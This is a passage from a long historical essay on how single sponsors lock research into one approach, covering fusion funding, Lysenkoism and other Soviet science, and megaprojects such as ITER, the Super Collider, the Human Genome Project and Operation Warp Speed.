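In *The Global Fusion Industry in 2025*, the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, surveyed 53 companies that had raised about $9.8 billion, including $2.6 billion in the previous year. Several are pursuing approaches that American government programmes had cut back or dropped. Type One Energy and Proxima Fusion are developing stellarators, Zap Energy passes a current through a column of plasma, and Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other. Realta Fusion, which grew out of the University of Wisconsin, is working on magnetic mirrors.

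The survey measures investors' hopes more than technical success. None of the companies had produced more energy than its machine consumed, and the survey comes from a trade group, which has an interest in showing growth. The money is also less spread out than the number of companies suggests. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone has raised close to $3 billion, and it is building a tokamak.

Some critics of a single AI project cite fusion as a warning. They argue that advocates of ever-larger tokamaks won control of government funding, and that progress became very slow because nobody could look for a better design. The mirror shutdown and the private revival give this some support. Laser fusion may be a better example, because Livermore's National Ignition Facility got its money from the nuclear weapons programme and did not have to compete with tokamaks for the energy research budget. In December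 2022, an experiment there became the first in any laboratory to release more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target, although the lasers used about a hundred times as much electricity as the energy released.

The dates fit the critics' account poorly, however. Tokamak performance improved quickly for about 30 years after 1968, while the field was concentrating on tokamaks. Progress slowed later, after budgets had fallen and the next step had become ITER, a huge international machine still under construction. In 1976 American officials drew up plans showing that spending near the level of the time might never produce a working reactor, and actual spending soon fell below what the faster plans required.

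Other countries also moved to tokamaks, although the Department of Energy did not control their budgets. But Germany and Japan kept working on stellarators, and a Russian laboratory in Novosibirsk kept working on mirrors. Their machines have improved greatly but have not clearly overtaken the best tokamaks. If the United States had suppressed a much better design of either kind, these programmes would have had a fair chance of finding it. However, they had less money than the tokamak programmes, and nobody tested a mirror machine at the size Livermore had planned.

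New technology also explains part of the revival. Companies can now buy superconducting tape that allows much stronger magnets, and far better computers for designing complicated coils. Wisconsin's mirror experiment, which produced its first plasma in 2024, uses magnets from Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Mirrors in the 1980s could not have used such magnets, so the approach may have been tried too early.

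Fusion probably progressed slowly mainly because it lacked money, while central control had more influence on which alternatives survived. A department with several independent fusion offices would still have had to close something in 1986, but it might have run the mirror machine for a year first.

### Urgency, money and a rival inside the system

Urgency had opposite effects in weapons and reactors. During the war it led officials to pay for several methods at once, which is the better choice by Nelson's arithmetic when delay is very harmful. In 1953 the government was also in a hurry, but it had no comparable budget for civil power, so it chose the reactor that was closest to ready. Urgency seems to increase variety only when the sponsor can afford to build the alternatives.

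Money alone did not protect these programmes either. The wartime project had almost unlimited funds when it dropped the centrifuge, and the AEC was spending heavily on breeders when it ended the molten-salt programme. The mirror fusion programme is the only one of the three that a shrinking budget clearly helped to close.

Livermore's weapons programme had outside supporters, which the reactor and fusion minorities lacked. The armed forces wanted particular warheads and could take an interest in whichever laboratory offered a better one, while members of Congress supported the competition itself. The mirror group also competed with the tokamak physicists, and a senior official valued it for keeping them alert, but one office paid for both. Like Livermore, thermal diffusion and laser fusion had support that did not depend on people who preferred another approach. The navy backed thermal diffusion,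 and the weapons programme backed laser fusion.

Such backers also make a rival laboratory harder to close. When the Cold War ended and demand for new warheads collapsed, both weapons laboratories argued for keeping two design teams and looked for new missions to help pay for them, and both laboratories are still open.

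## State-run science in the Soviet Union

Livermore's weapon designers could seek support from the armed forces or Congress. Soviet scientists also had several possible sponsors, but all of them answered to the Communist Party. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes a three-part system, in place by the early 1930s, made up of the universities, the Academy of Sciences and the institutes of the industrial ministries. By 1990, industry received 87% of the research and development budget, mostly for military work.

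The Academy ran most basic research. In *President of Stalin's Academy*, Kojevnikov (1996) explains that it had once been an assembly of a few respected scholars. In the 1930s the government took direct control of it, moved it to Moscow and gave it many more institutes, making it a substitute for a ministry of science. University professors complained that the Academy's members monopolised journals and resources. The party's Central Committee oversaw all these bodies, and its officials approved even the date of a physics conference.

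The Soviet system, which produced the tokamak, still left some room for disagreement. The Academy, the ministries and the universities competed for institutes and money, so a scientist refused by one could sometimes work for another. But a party ruling could bar an approach from all of them at once, as happened with genetics in August 1948.

### Lysenko's promises

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. Its best-known leader, Nikolai Vavilov, built a unique seed collection and a national network of plant-breeding stations. Then Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms, harvests collapsed, and the government wanted a quick remedy. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, offered vernalisation, which meant chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed it would greatly increase yields and, wrongly, that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

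Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, report that four experts called vernalisation, a seed treatment, promising in 1929 but advised thorough testing first. In 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it anyway. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, while Lysenko promised one in two or three. By 1935 vernalisation had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated, and Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems.

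Any sponsor could have made the same mistake up to this point, but elsewhere four years of poor results would have helped Lysenko's critics. The Soviet state shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 members between 1936 and 1938, and Lysenko became the academy's president. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, after Lysenko and a colleague denounced him, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. The purge was nationwide, and nobody knows exactly how many geneticists died in it.

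Genetics nevertheless survived because universities, which Lysenko did not control, continued to teach it. After the war his critics regained some ground. The Academy of Sciences approved a plan for a second genetics institute, since Lysenko ran the existing one. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who supervised science for the Central Committee, criticised Lysenko before party officials. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Lysenko complained to Stalin and Zhdanov had to apologise.

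Historians disagree about how close Lysenko's critics came to winning. Kojevnikov thinks Lysenko had almost lost before he appealed to Stalin, and that the outcome of such disputes was not fixed in advance. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was bound to win. In October 1947 Stalin had already written to Lysenko that Lysenko's school of biology, named after the plant breeder Ivan Michurin, was the only scientific one. The country had just suffered another famine, and Lysenko was promising a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. The letter was private, so the critics may have had less chance than they thought.

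### The August 1948 session

About 700 people attended the agricultural academy's session from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin had edited Lysenko's opening speech. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted immediately. Kojevnikov compares the session to a party congress, after which the losing side had to stop arguing.

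The other employers followed. On 9 August the Central Committee's secretariat began replacing the heads of the main agricultural and biological colleges. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's followers. By 26 August the Academy of Sciences had passed a resolution that removed senior biologists, closed laboratories and ordered new research plans and editorial boards, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Party Control of Science-Genetics*. Officials withdrew textbooks and destroyed mutant strains. In less than three weeks, geneticists lost their jobs and journals, and no other Soviet institution was left that might have taken them in.

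Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948 alone, including 66 professors. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership at several thousand. Another common figure, for the whole campaign, is more than 3,000 biologists dismissed or imprisoned. These totals cover different periods and punishments, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

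An employer with complete control of a field could do much of this without police, by dismissing people, closing laboratories and choosing journal editors. But few monopolies can arrest their critics, and the memory of the 1930s helps to explain why so few people objected in 1948. Iurii Polianskii, a biologist who lost his post as head of Leningrad State University, recalled that people feared they would incriminate their friends under torture. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a peaceful monopoly would treat dissent, but a better one to what happens when every employer has to obey the same scientific ruling.

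Some people found ways around the ruling. Pavel Luk'ianenko had bred a high-yield, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but told the session that he had followed Lysenko's doctrine. The Academy's president, Nikolai's brother, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, endorsed Lysenko in public. In return he could conduct the Academy's purge himself, and the Academy lost fewer staff than the universities did.

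Genetics recovered slowly after Stalin's death in 1953 because his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also supported Lysenko. The discovery of DNA's double helix had made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to people outside biology. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against his dominance. Physics institutes in the Academy opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957, where some geneticists could resume their work. Genetics returned fully to teaching only after Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

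Even then, Lysenko's followers kept many posts in agricultural colleges and trained new students. The official who had chaired the 1948 session was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. The authorities punished people who wrote about the affair. *The Rise and Fall of T. D. Lysenko*, by the biologist Zhores Medvedev, circulated only underground. After it was published in English, the state confined Medvedev to a psychiatric hospital and later expelled him from the country. Borinskaya and colleagues date the end of the tacit ban on criticising Lysenko to the mid-1980s, while *Human genetics in troubled times and places* puts it around 1990.

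### Why physics did better

After the August session, physicists at Moscow University tried to use the same method against their rivals in the Academy. They and their allies prepared a conference for 600 people in March 1949. Its organising committee met 41 times, but the conference never took place. Speakers had planned to accuse prominent physicists of philosophical "idealism" and of "cosmopolitanism", a charge that officials used mainly against Jews.

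The records show only that the Central Committee's secretariat postponed the conference in April without setting a new date. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* repeats the usual explanation, that the bomb project saved physics. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, supposedly told the security chief Lavrenty Beria that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. Kojevnikov doubts this because no document supports it and Kurchatov had not yet proved that he could build a bomb. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet bureaucratic manoeuvre, and thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory.

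The bomb probably gave physicists general protection, even if Kurchatov never made that appeal. The state needed them, and the critics left people in the bomb project alone. Physicists also had a stronger institutional position than geneticists. Sergei Vavilov insisted that the Academy help organise the conference, whereas Lysenko had prepared his session in secret and most of his critics had missed it. Pechenkin concludes that the ideological campaigns did little damage to research in physics and chemistry but encouraged conformism and narrowed what researchers considered.

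The party sometimes ruled against home-grown doctrines. In June 1950 Stalin joined a dispute in linguistics and rejected an anti-Western theory in favour of the standard comparative method. This was a better decision than his ruling on biology, but linguists had no more power to appeal than biologists had.

### Copying the IBM System/360

In the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment. This variety was expensive because computers of one design could not run programs or use storage devices made for another. In 1964, the American company IBM had announced System/360, a family of small and large computers that all ran the same software. Soviet planners wanted a similar family, which they later called the ES series.

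A government commission recommended IBM's System/360 architecture in January 1967. An architecture is the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on, so Soviet engineers could design their own circuits and still run IBM's software. Przhijalkovskiy, one of the chief designers of the ES computers, reports in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that practically everyone agreed and nobody proposed an alternative. Malinovsky (2010) reports one objection in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, from the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov. Later that year, Glushkov and Bashir Rameev, who had designed a partly compatible Soviet family called Ural, proposed a new Soviet architecture. They warned that a design from 1963 and 1964 would be obsolete in the 1970s.

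By 1969 the main alternative was no longer purely Soviet, because Rameev and a deputy minister, Mikhail Sulim, wanted to work with the British company ICL, whose System 4 computers resembled IBM's. Rameev took notes when the two sides met the minister of the radio industry that December.

IBM's supporters pointed out that it had the largest software library in the world. East German engineers were already copying one model, and Soviet teams had design documents for thousands of parts. Changing course would delay them by one to two years. They also had little software of their own to lose. Levin, the deputy chief designer, wrote in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country had seriously tried to create a comparable operating system.

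Their opponents replied that an American embargo prevented IBM from helping. Sulim estimated that mastering IBM's operating system would take 2,200 person-years. ICL offered full documentation, training and joint work on the next generation of computers. Sergei Lebedev, the country's most eminent computer designer, argued that IBM's architecture would not suit the largest machines and that programmers would learn more by developing a system with the British. Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president, said that without their own designs "we will simply repeat what others have already done", but he opposed starting work with ICL immediately. The minister chose IBM. Sulim and Rameev left the project for other government posts.

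The ES series brought the software its supporters wanted. From 1973 customers received operating systems and translators for standard programming languages. Engineers adapted parts of this software for older Soviet computers. By 1989 ten ES models made up about three-quarters of the country's 13,613 general-purpose computers.

Figures from Malinovsky, who sides with the opponents, show how old these designs were. The most common model, a quarter of the total, entered production in 1974 and matched an IBM computer from 1965. The other nine appeared between one and seven years after their IBM equivalents. The lag did not grow steadily, and two of the most common models were only a year behind. But the comparison covers nominal speed but not reliability, which Levin admits was poor in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*. Soviet computing had also lagged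 before 1967, so the figures cannot show how a Soviet-designed series would have performed.

The loss of design skill is harder to measure. Malinovsky argues that the decision started a habit of copying, which later extended to American microprocessors and ended with large imports of foreign computers. Levin denies that the engineers merely copied, since they designed the circuits themselves, but concedes that the largest ES machines took much too long. Some original work continued, including a successful parallel computer called the PS-2000. Levin also considers the quarrel over IBM and ICL unimportant because their designs were similar. That is a fair point about the hardware, but joint development with ICL might have kept more Soviet engineers working on new architectures.

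Choosing a common standard was reasonable, and several Western companies built computers much like IBM's. Unlike Soviet customers, however, Western customers could still buy something else. Levin recalls that Soviet officials took little interest in minicomputers until the American PDP-11 appeared in 1970, which Soviet engineers then copied too.

Malinovsky describes an earlier computer, Setun, which Nikolai Brusentsov built at Moscow University in 1958. It used three-valued digits instead of binary ones. It was cheap and reliable, and foreign customers wanted it. But the factory in Kazan had no financial reason to produce it and stopped after 50 machines, and there was no second manufacturer. The foreign trade ministry filled none of the orders. The university later moved Brusentsov's laboratory to an attic and scrapped the prototype. Binary computers also became standard in countries with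 many manufacturers, so Setun may not have been a better approach, but Soviet customers had no chance to decide.

### Rival design bureaus

Soviet aircraft designers had more independence. RAND's *R&D in Soviet Aviation* describes how one ministry controlled research, design and manufacture but kept them in separate organisations. According to Acquisition Talk's *Was the Soviet aircraft industry marked by profit-motive capitalism?* (2021), design bureaus took the initiative and the ministry chose which aircraft to produce. In the late 1940s, for example, two bureaus each put a swept-wing jet fighter into production, and the government then concentrated on one of them, the MiG-15.

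In *The process of Soviet weapons design*, Alexander (1978) found that Soviet weapons were simple, shared many parts and improved in small steps. They were generally less advanced than American ones but often no less useful to the armed forces. The design bureaus therefore seem to have given the armed forces a choice between good designs more often than between radically different approaches.

Rocket designers disagreed about more basic questions. Sergei Korolev was developing the N-1, a giant Moon rocket that would send up a lander and a mother ship. His rival Vladimir Chelomey proposed another, the UR-700, which would fly a crew directly to the lunar surface. Korolev also fell out with Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, over which propellants the N-1 should burn, and Glushko took his engines to Chelomey.

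A state with only one rocket bureau could have ended Glushko's approach, so in this respect competition worked. It also produced Chelomey's smaller UR-500, later called Proton, which launched spacecraft for decades. But there were fewer engine designers to choose from than rocket designers. Without Glushko, Korolev had to rely on a bureau that had made aircraft engines. The N-1 failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972, and the project cost 4.5 billion roubles.

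Lindroos writes that the Soviet Union had no single plan for reaching the Moon because rival bureaus designed and built hardware long before the leadership chose between them. In 1965 the government was still ordering Korolev and Chelomey to unify their lunar projects. The Manhattan Project had the resources for such parallel work and adjusted it as results came in, whereas Chelomey's budget depended heavily on Khrushchev's favour.

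Rivalry was only one reason for the failure. The United States committed to a landing in 1961, but in the spring of 1964 Korolev was still asking Khrushchev for a full commitment, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*. Siddiqi also lists poor management, technical limitations and shortages. A single bureau would have wasted less effort but might have had most of the same problems.

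### Which features of state control produced lock-in

The four fields had the same ultimate sponsor but differed in three conditions.

| Field | Cost of open dissent | Test of results that leaders could not easily control | Other employers within the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics, from 1948 | Dismissal and fear of arrest | Weak, because Lysenko reported his own successes | Almost none until 1956 |
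| Physics | Pressure to confess errors in public | The bomb had to explode | Several Academy institutes, the bomb project and universities |
| General-purpose computers | Loss of influence over the project | Comparison with foreign computers | Few, and none with a rival series |
| Aircraft and rockets | Loss of a contract or a patron's favour | Flight tests and foreign rivals | Competing design bureaus |

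The lack of a second employer seems to have mattered most. Soviet genetics survived the arrests of the 1930s while universities still employed geneticists, and it nearly disappeared in 1948, when universities had to stop employing them. It began to recover when physics institutes offered geneticists posts, eight years before Lysenko lost his last patron. Soviet computing also lost its main line of domestic designs, without any arrests, although abandoning that line may have been the right choice.

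The lack of an outside test helps explain why the mistake in genetics lasted so long. Lysenko could replace each failed promise with a new one, whereas a rocket designer could not hide an explosion from the government that had paid for the rocket. Punishment made the remaining tests less useful, because it gave breeders who succeeded with genetics a reason to credit Lysenko. It also made agreement among biologists worthless as evidence.

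The three conditions reinforced one another, and four well-known cases are not enough to separate their effects precisely. A sole institution in a democracy could not arrest its critics, but it could still be the only employer in its field and the only judge of its own results. Soviet geneticists had colleagues abroad who continued the work, but there would be no such colleagues if one institution controlled a field worldwide.

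## Large projects with one sponsor

The Soviet Communist Party could close off an approach because it controlled every employer. A democratic government can leave scientists with almost as little choice by funding a machine so expensive that nobody will build a second one. These projects typically cost more than a billion dollars and take a decade or longer. Planners usually choose an approach before construction begins, when the evidence about rival designs is weakest.

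### Why large projects commit early

Finance ministries want to know what they are buying, so scientists who need their money have to propose a specific design with a price and a completion date. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* observes that governments have often approved projects before engineers had finished the design. Owners with a monopoly took little risk, because they could pass extra costs on to customers or taxpayers. In the Cato Institute's *Megaprojects*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg lists early overcommitment to one concept as a common feature of megaprojects and says it leaves the study of alternatives weak or absent.

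After approval, other people come to depend on the design. Companies win contracts for particular parts, regions expect jobs, and young researchers spend years preparing for a machine that does not exist yet. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2013) points out that commitment to an ineffective plan can take hold either before or after the decision to build. The paper covers transport projects. Research projects can carry the further risk that the design will not work, which engineers can rule out for a bridge or railway.

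A sponsor can become locked into a worse design without any error of reasoning if a better one arrives too late, because money already spent on a project lowers the cost of finishing it. Suppose a machine will cost €12 billion in total, and engineers then find a design that would do the same job for €7 billion. If the sponsor has spent €4 billion, finishing the old machine takes another €8 billion, so switching saves €1 billion. If it has already spent €6 billion, finishing takes only another €6 billion, so it should keep the old design.

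### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason with knowledge. According to the *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the programme's founders expected logical inference to be the central function of future computers. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, a computer given a rule about grandmothers and the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father can conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother. The founders also chose parallel hardware, which divides work among many processors, because a computer can apply many rules at once.

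*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the programme cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. They built workstations for logic programs and then five parallel machines with about a thousand processors in total. They also wrote an operating system, a parallel language called KL1, and programs that proved theorems, compared proteins and applied legal rules. The machines worked, but hardly anyone outside the programme wanted them.

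Ordinary computers improved too quickly for special machines to compete. From about 1986 the fastest microprocessors gained roughly 50% in speed each year, because millions of customers were paying for their development. At that rate, a special machine that took four years to design had to be planned with a fivefold speed advantage just to match them when it was finished. Logic programs also ran on ordinary workstations, so customers had little reason to buy a machine that ran nothing else well. Faster inference also could not fix the problems with writing rules by hand, which was slow and left programs unable to handle situations their programmers had not foreseen.

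Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis". The hypothesis was reasonable in 1982, but the programme had no good way to reject it because the language, the operating system and the processors all depended on it. The engineers did make changes within it. They started from the logic language Prolog, but in KL1 they dropped its automatic search for alternative answers so that programs would run well in parallel.

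The mistake did little lasting harm to computing. Japanese companies kept making conventional computers, and the ministry's next programme, which began in 1992, included neural networks. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* recounts that a two-year follow-on project moved KL1 to ordinary Unix machines before the institute closed in March 1995. The software could then run without the hardware its designers had thought essential.

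### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project began in October 2013 with €1 billion in promised funding over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could simulate a human brain at the level of individual cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists thought this far-fetched. Biologists had known the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still could not predict the worm's behaviour from it, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

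In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the cut provoked a protest by more than 150 scientists. Their letter, the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), supported the goal of understanding the brain but called the project divisive. It asked for an independent review, threatened a boycott, and soon had more than 800 signatures.

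At first the European Commission defended the project's right to set its own scientific scope and agreed only to examine its management, according to Science|Business's *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). In September the project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 experts. Scientific American reported that all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee's report, published in March 2015, criticized the concentration of power in a few scientists, including Markram, and asked the project to break its simulation into smaller tasks, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). The committee also recommended that the project set fewer priorities, choose goals it could reach in the time available, bring back cognitive research, and hold open competitions for outside groups.

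The board voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*, and a larger board took over. The project then combined its simulations with research on behaviour and put most of its later effort into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, models and computing tools.

*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the final evaluation, is very positive. It credits the project with more than 3,000 publications, a detailed three-dimensional brain atlas and personalised brain models that doctors were testing in epilepsy surgery. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS. Such targets measure a tool's popularity better than they measure understanding, and Pipa and colleagues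 concede that the brain "is still not fully understood". Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". The project's funding totalled €607 million. Pipa and colleagues describe all of it as EU funding, while Scientific American attributes €406 million to the EU.

The critics succeeded partly because they had university posts and national grants and so did not depend on the project, which needed their data and cooperation. An approaching second round of funding also gave the Commission an opportunity to insist on changes. Although the critics got the project broadened, they did not secure a rival to it, and several groups that might have used the money differently had already left.

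### When Congress cancelled the Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was planned as an 87-kilometre ring in Texas that would smash protons together at 20 times the energy of any earlier accelerator. The project's director, Roy Schwitters, said in a report by the Texas television station KIII that the first cost estimate had left out important items because the designers expected to build at Fermilab, an existing laboratory near Chicago. Widening the opening of the beam tube by one centimetre later added $1 billion to the cost because the change had to be repeated thousands of times.

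The estimated cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $4.4 billion to at least $11 billion, and Congress cancelled the project in October 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Sunk costs can't have been decisive, since at least $9 billion had yet to be spent.

About half of the project's scientists left physics, according to a 1994 survey by the journal *Science* cited in Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. The historian Michael Riordan writes that the cancellation ended more than four decades of American leadership in the field. In Inside Science's *Superconducting Super Collider* (2017), he added that funding for particle physics had been flat or falling since. This disappointed critics who had hoped to free money for smaller projects in the same field. A sponsor willing to pay for one exciting machine may have no interest in spending the same amount on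 ten modest ones.

Particle physics continued because there was a second sponsor. The European laboratory CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider, which became the "sole candidate" for a new machine of this kind. In 2012, physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, a main target of the Super Collider in Texas. If the Super Collider had been the only such project, the search for the Higgs might have stopped for decades. But CERN's collider used the same approach at about a third of the Super Collider's planned energy, and no machine has yet reached the range that the Super Collider would have explored.

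### ITER and the cost of shared ownership

ITER, the giant tokamak under construction in southern France, has seven members: the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly by making parts. In October 2026, for example, a group of European companies finished Europe's last section of the reactor's vacuum vessel (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Each member gains industrial experience, and none can easily take over the project.

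The same arrangement makes redesign hard. A change to one part can force changes to parts that other countries are already making under their own contracts, and the members then have to agree on who pays. Leaving is also unattractive because a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost. Russia still has a role despite the EU's sanctions over the war in Ukraine, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026).

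Redesigning ITER was easier before its members had divided up the work. In 1998 they had a complete design for a larger machine, which several governments considered too expensive. The United States pulled out for some years, and the others produced a smaller version at about half the cost. The members signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Since then ITER has made significant changes, such as lining the reactor with tungsten instead of toxic beryllium, but it has kept the basic design.

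Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* that ITER was originally supposed to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016. By 2016 the estimate was about €20 billion. In October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Under a 2024 plan, research would begin in 2034, followed in 2039 by experiments with the fuel mixture a power station would use.

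ITER installed the sixth of its nine reactor modules almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed in late November and that the last two are due by mid-2027.

ITER's assembly is progressing well, but that does not show that its members chose the right machine. A team starting today could use stronger magnets to design a smaller tokamak. Finishing ITER may well still be right, because it could answer questions about burning plasma that no small experiment can. But the European Commission is now hedging in its December 2026 fusion strategy by favouring no single approach and proposing separate test facilities for magnetic and laser fusion.

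### LIGO's decades on one method

A long commitment to one method can be the right choice. The US National Science Foundation spent about $1.1 billion over some 40 years on LIGO, an observatory that looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein predicted in 1916. Each of LIGO's two detectors sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other, by less than a thousandth of the width of a proton, and the returning beams reveal the difference.

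LIGO observed from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. After an upgrade, it recorded its first in September 2015, from two black holes that had merged more than a billion years earlier.

The foundation had good reasons for its patience. Since the 1970s, astronomers had watched two stars spiral towards each other at almost exactly the rate Einstein's theory predicted from the loss of energy to gravitational waves. Physicists could also calculate how sensitive a detector had to be, so they knew that the first version would need luck to detect anything. Eight years without a detection was therefore weak evidence against the method. A project without such a theory would have had trouble telling whether its instrument was too insensitive or its underlying idea was wrong.

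The foundation also committed in stages. It first built tunnels and vacuum tubes good enough for later detectors, so engineers could redesign the detectors without rebuilding the site. Meanwhile, a German-British team tested new ways to hang mirrors and tune the laser light in a 600-metre detector near Hanover, and LIGO adopted several of them. Into the 2000s, other groups ran a cheaper kind of detector, a large metal bar that a gravitational wave would set ringing. The commitment to one method was therefore less complete than it looks. People also praise the foundation's patience because the project succeeded.

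### How a rival changed the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the three billion letters of human DNA. The US government was the main sponsor, and Britain's Wellcome Trust paid for much of the rest. Machines could read only about 500 letters at a time, so researchers first divided the genome into large pieces, worked out their order, and then broke up and read each piece. This method was slow but made it easier to put the letters back in the right place.

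In 1997 the geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Eugene Myers proposed breaking up the whole human genome at once and reassembling it by computer. Leaders of the public project rejected the idea because human DNA contains many repeated passages, which could lead the computer to join the wrong fragments. A year later the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would use this method to finish sequencing the genome by 2001 for roughly a tenth of the public budget, and Myers went to work there.

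The Wellcome Trust sharply increased its funding within days of the announcement. The public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, concentrated work in its largest centres, and decided to publish a rough draft before perfecting each section. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project kept its piece-by-piece method for the human genome, but public laboratories later used the whole-genome method for the mouse.

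It is less clear that Celera's method was better. Celera combined the public project's data with its own, and the two sides disagreed for years about how much its results depended on the public data. Celera also restricted access to its results, while the public project released new data within 24 hours. The competition led to an earlier draft and a serious trial of a rejected method, but if Celera had worked alone, less data would have been open.

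Venter could compete because the entry cost was low for a project of this size. The public project cost about $7 billion in 2023 dollars, according to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?*, but a rival could use its published data for free and buy the same sequencing machines. Nobody could have challenged the Super Collider this way.

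### Operation Warp Speed's six vaccines

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to obtain 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first doses by January 2021. Its scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, had run vaccine development at GlaxoSmithKline. In the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020), Slaoui said the team decided on its first day to use four vaccine technologies, with two vaccines for each, to hedge against failure, delay and poor execution.

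GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists the criteria for selecting vaccines. Each candidate had to use one of the four technologies and have strong results from animals or early human trials. It also had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020 and produce results by mid-2021. Its maker had to show it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by then.

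The programme supported six candidates from three of the technologies. It announced none from the fourth, a live virus that can still multiply.

| Developer | Technology | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | Emergency authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | Emergency authorisation in December 2020 |
| Janssen | Harmless virus carrying a gene | Authorisation in February 2021, later limited because of rare side effects |
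| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus carrying a gene | No authorisation, but wide use abroad |
| Novavax | Purified protein | Authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Purified protein | No authorisation |

The first two vaccines had an efficacy of about 95% in trials and reached the public less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic code. Production was slower, and companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021.

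Backing two developers for each technology proved useful. For both the virus-based and the protein vaccines, only one of the two candidates reached the American market. If the programme had chosen one company for each technology, it might have blamed the technology for that company's problems.

D'Souza and colleagues use an earlier model to show why variety matters. Four of the 20 vaccine candidates in the model each had a 28.8% chance of success. If their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 74.3%. But three of them used the same technology and could all fail together, which cut the chance to 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with a messenger RNA vaccine raised it to 65.8%, even though that vaccine's own chance of success was only 21.6%. Some experts had put the chance for messenger RNA close to zero, but it became the main technology in use.

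The portfolio covered several technologies, but all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the virus's surface, so a mistake about that target could have defeated them all. The programme also chose not to pursue vaccines designed to resist new variants. Pursuing them might have delayed the first doses. Pfizer declined development money and accepted only an advance order, so the programme doesn't deserve full credit for Pfizer's vaccine.

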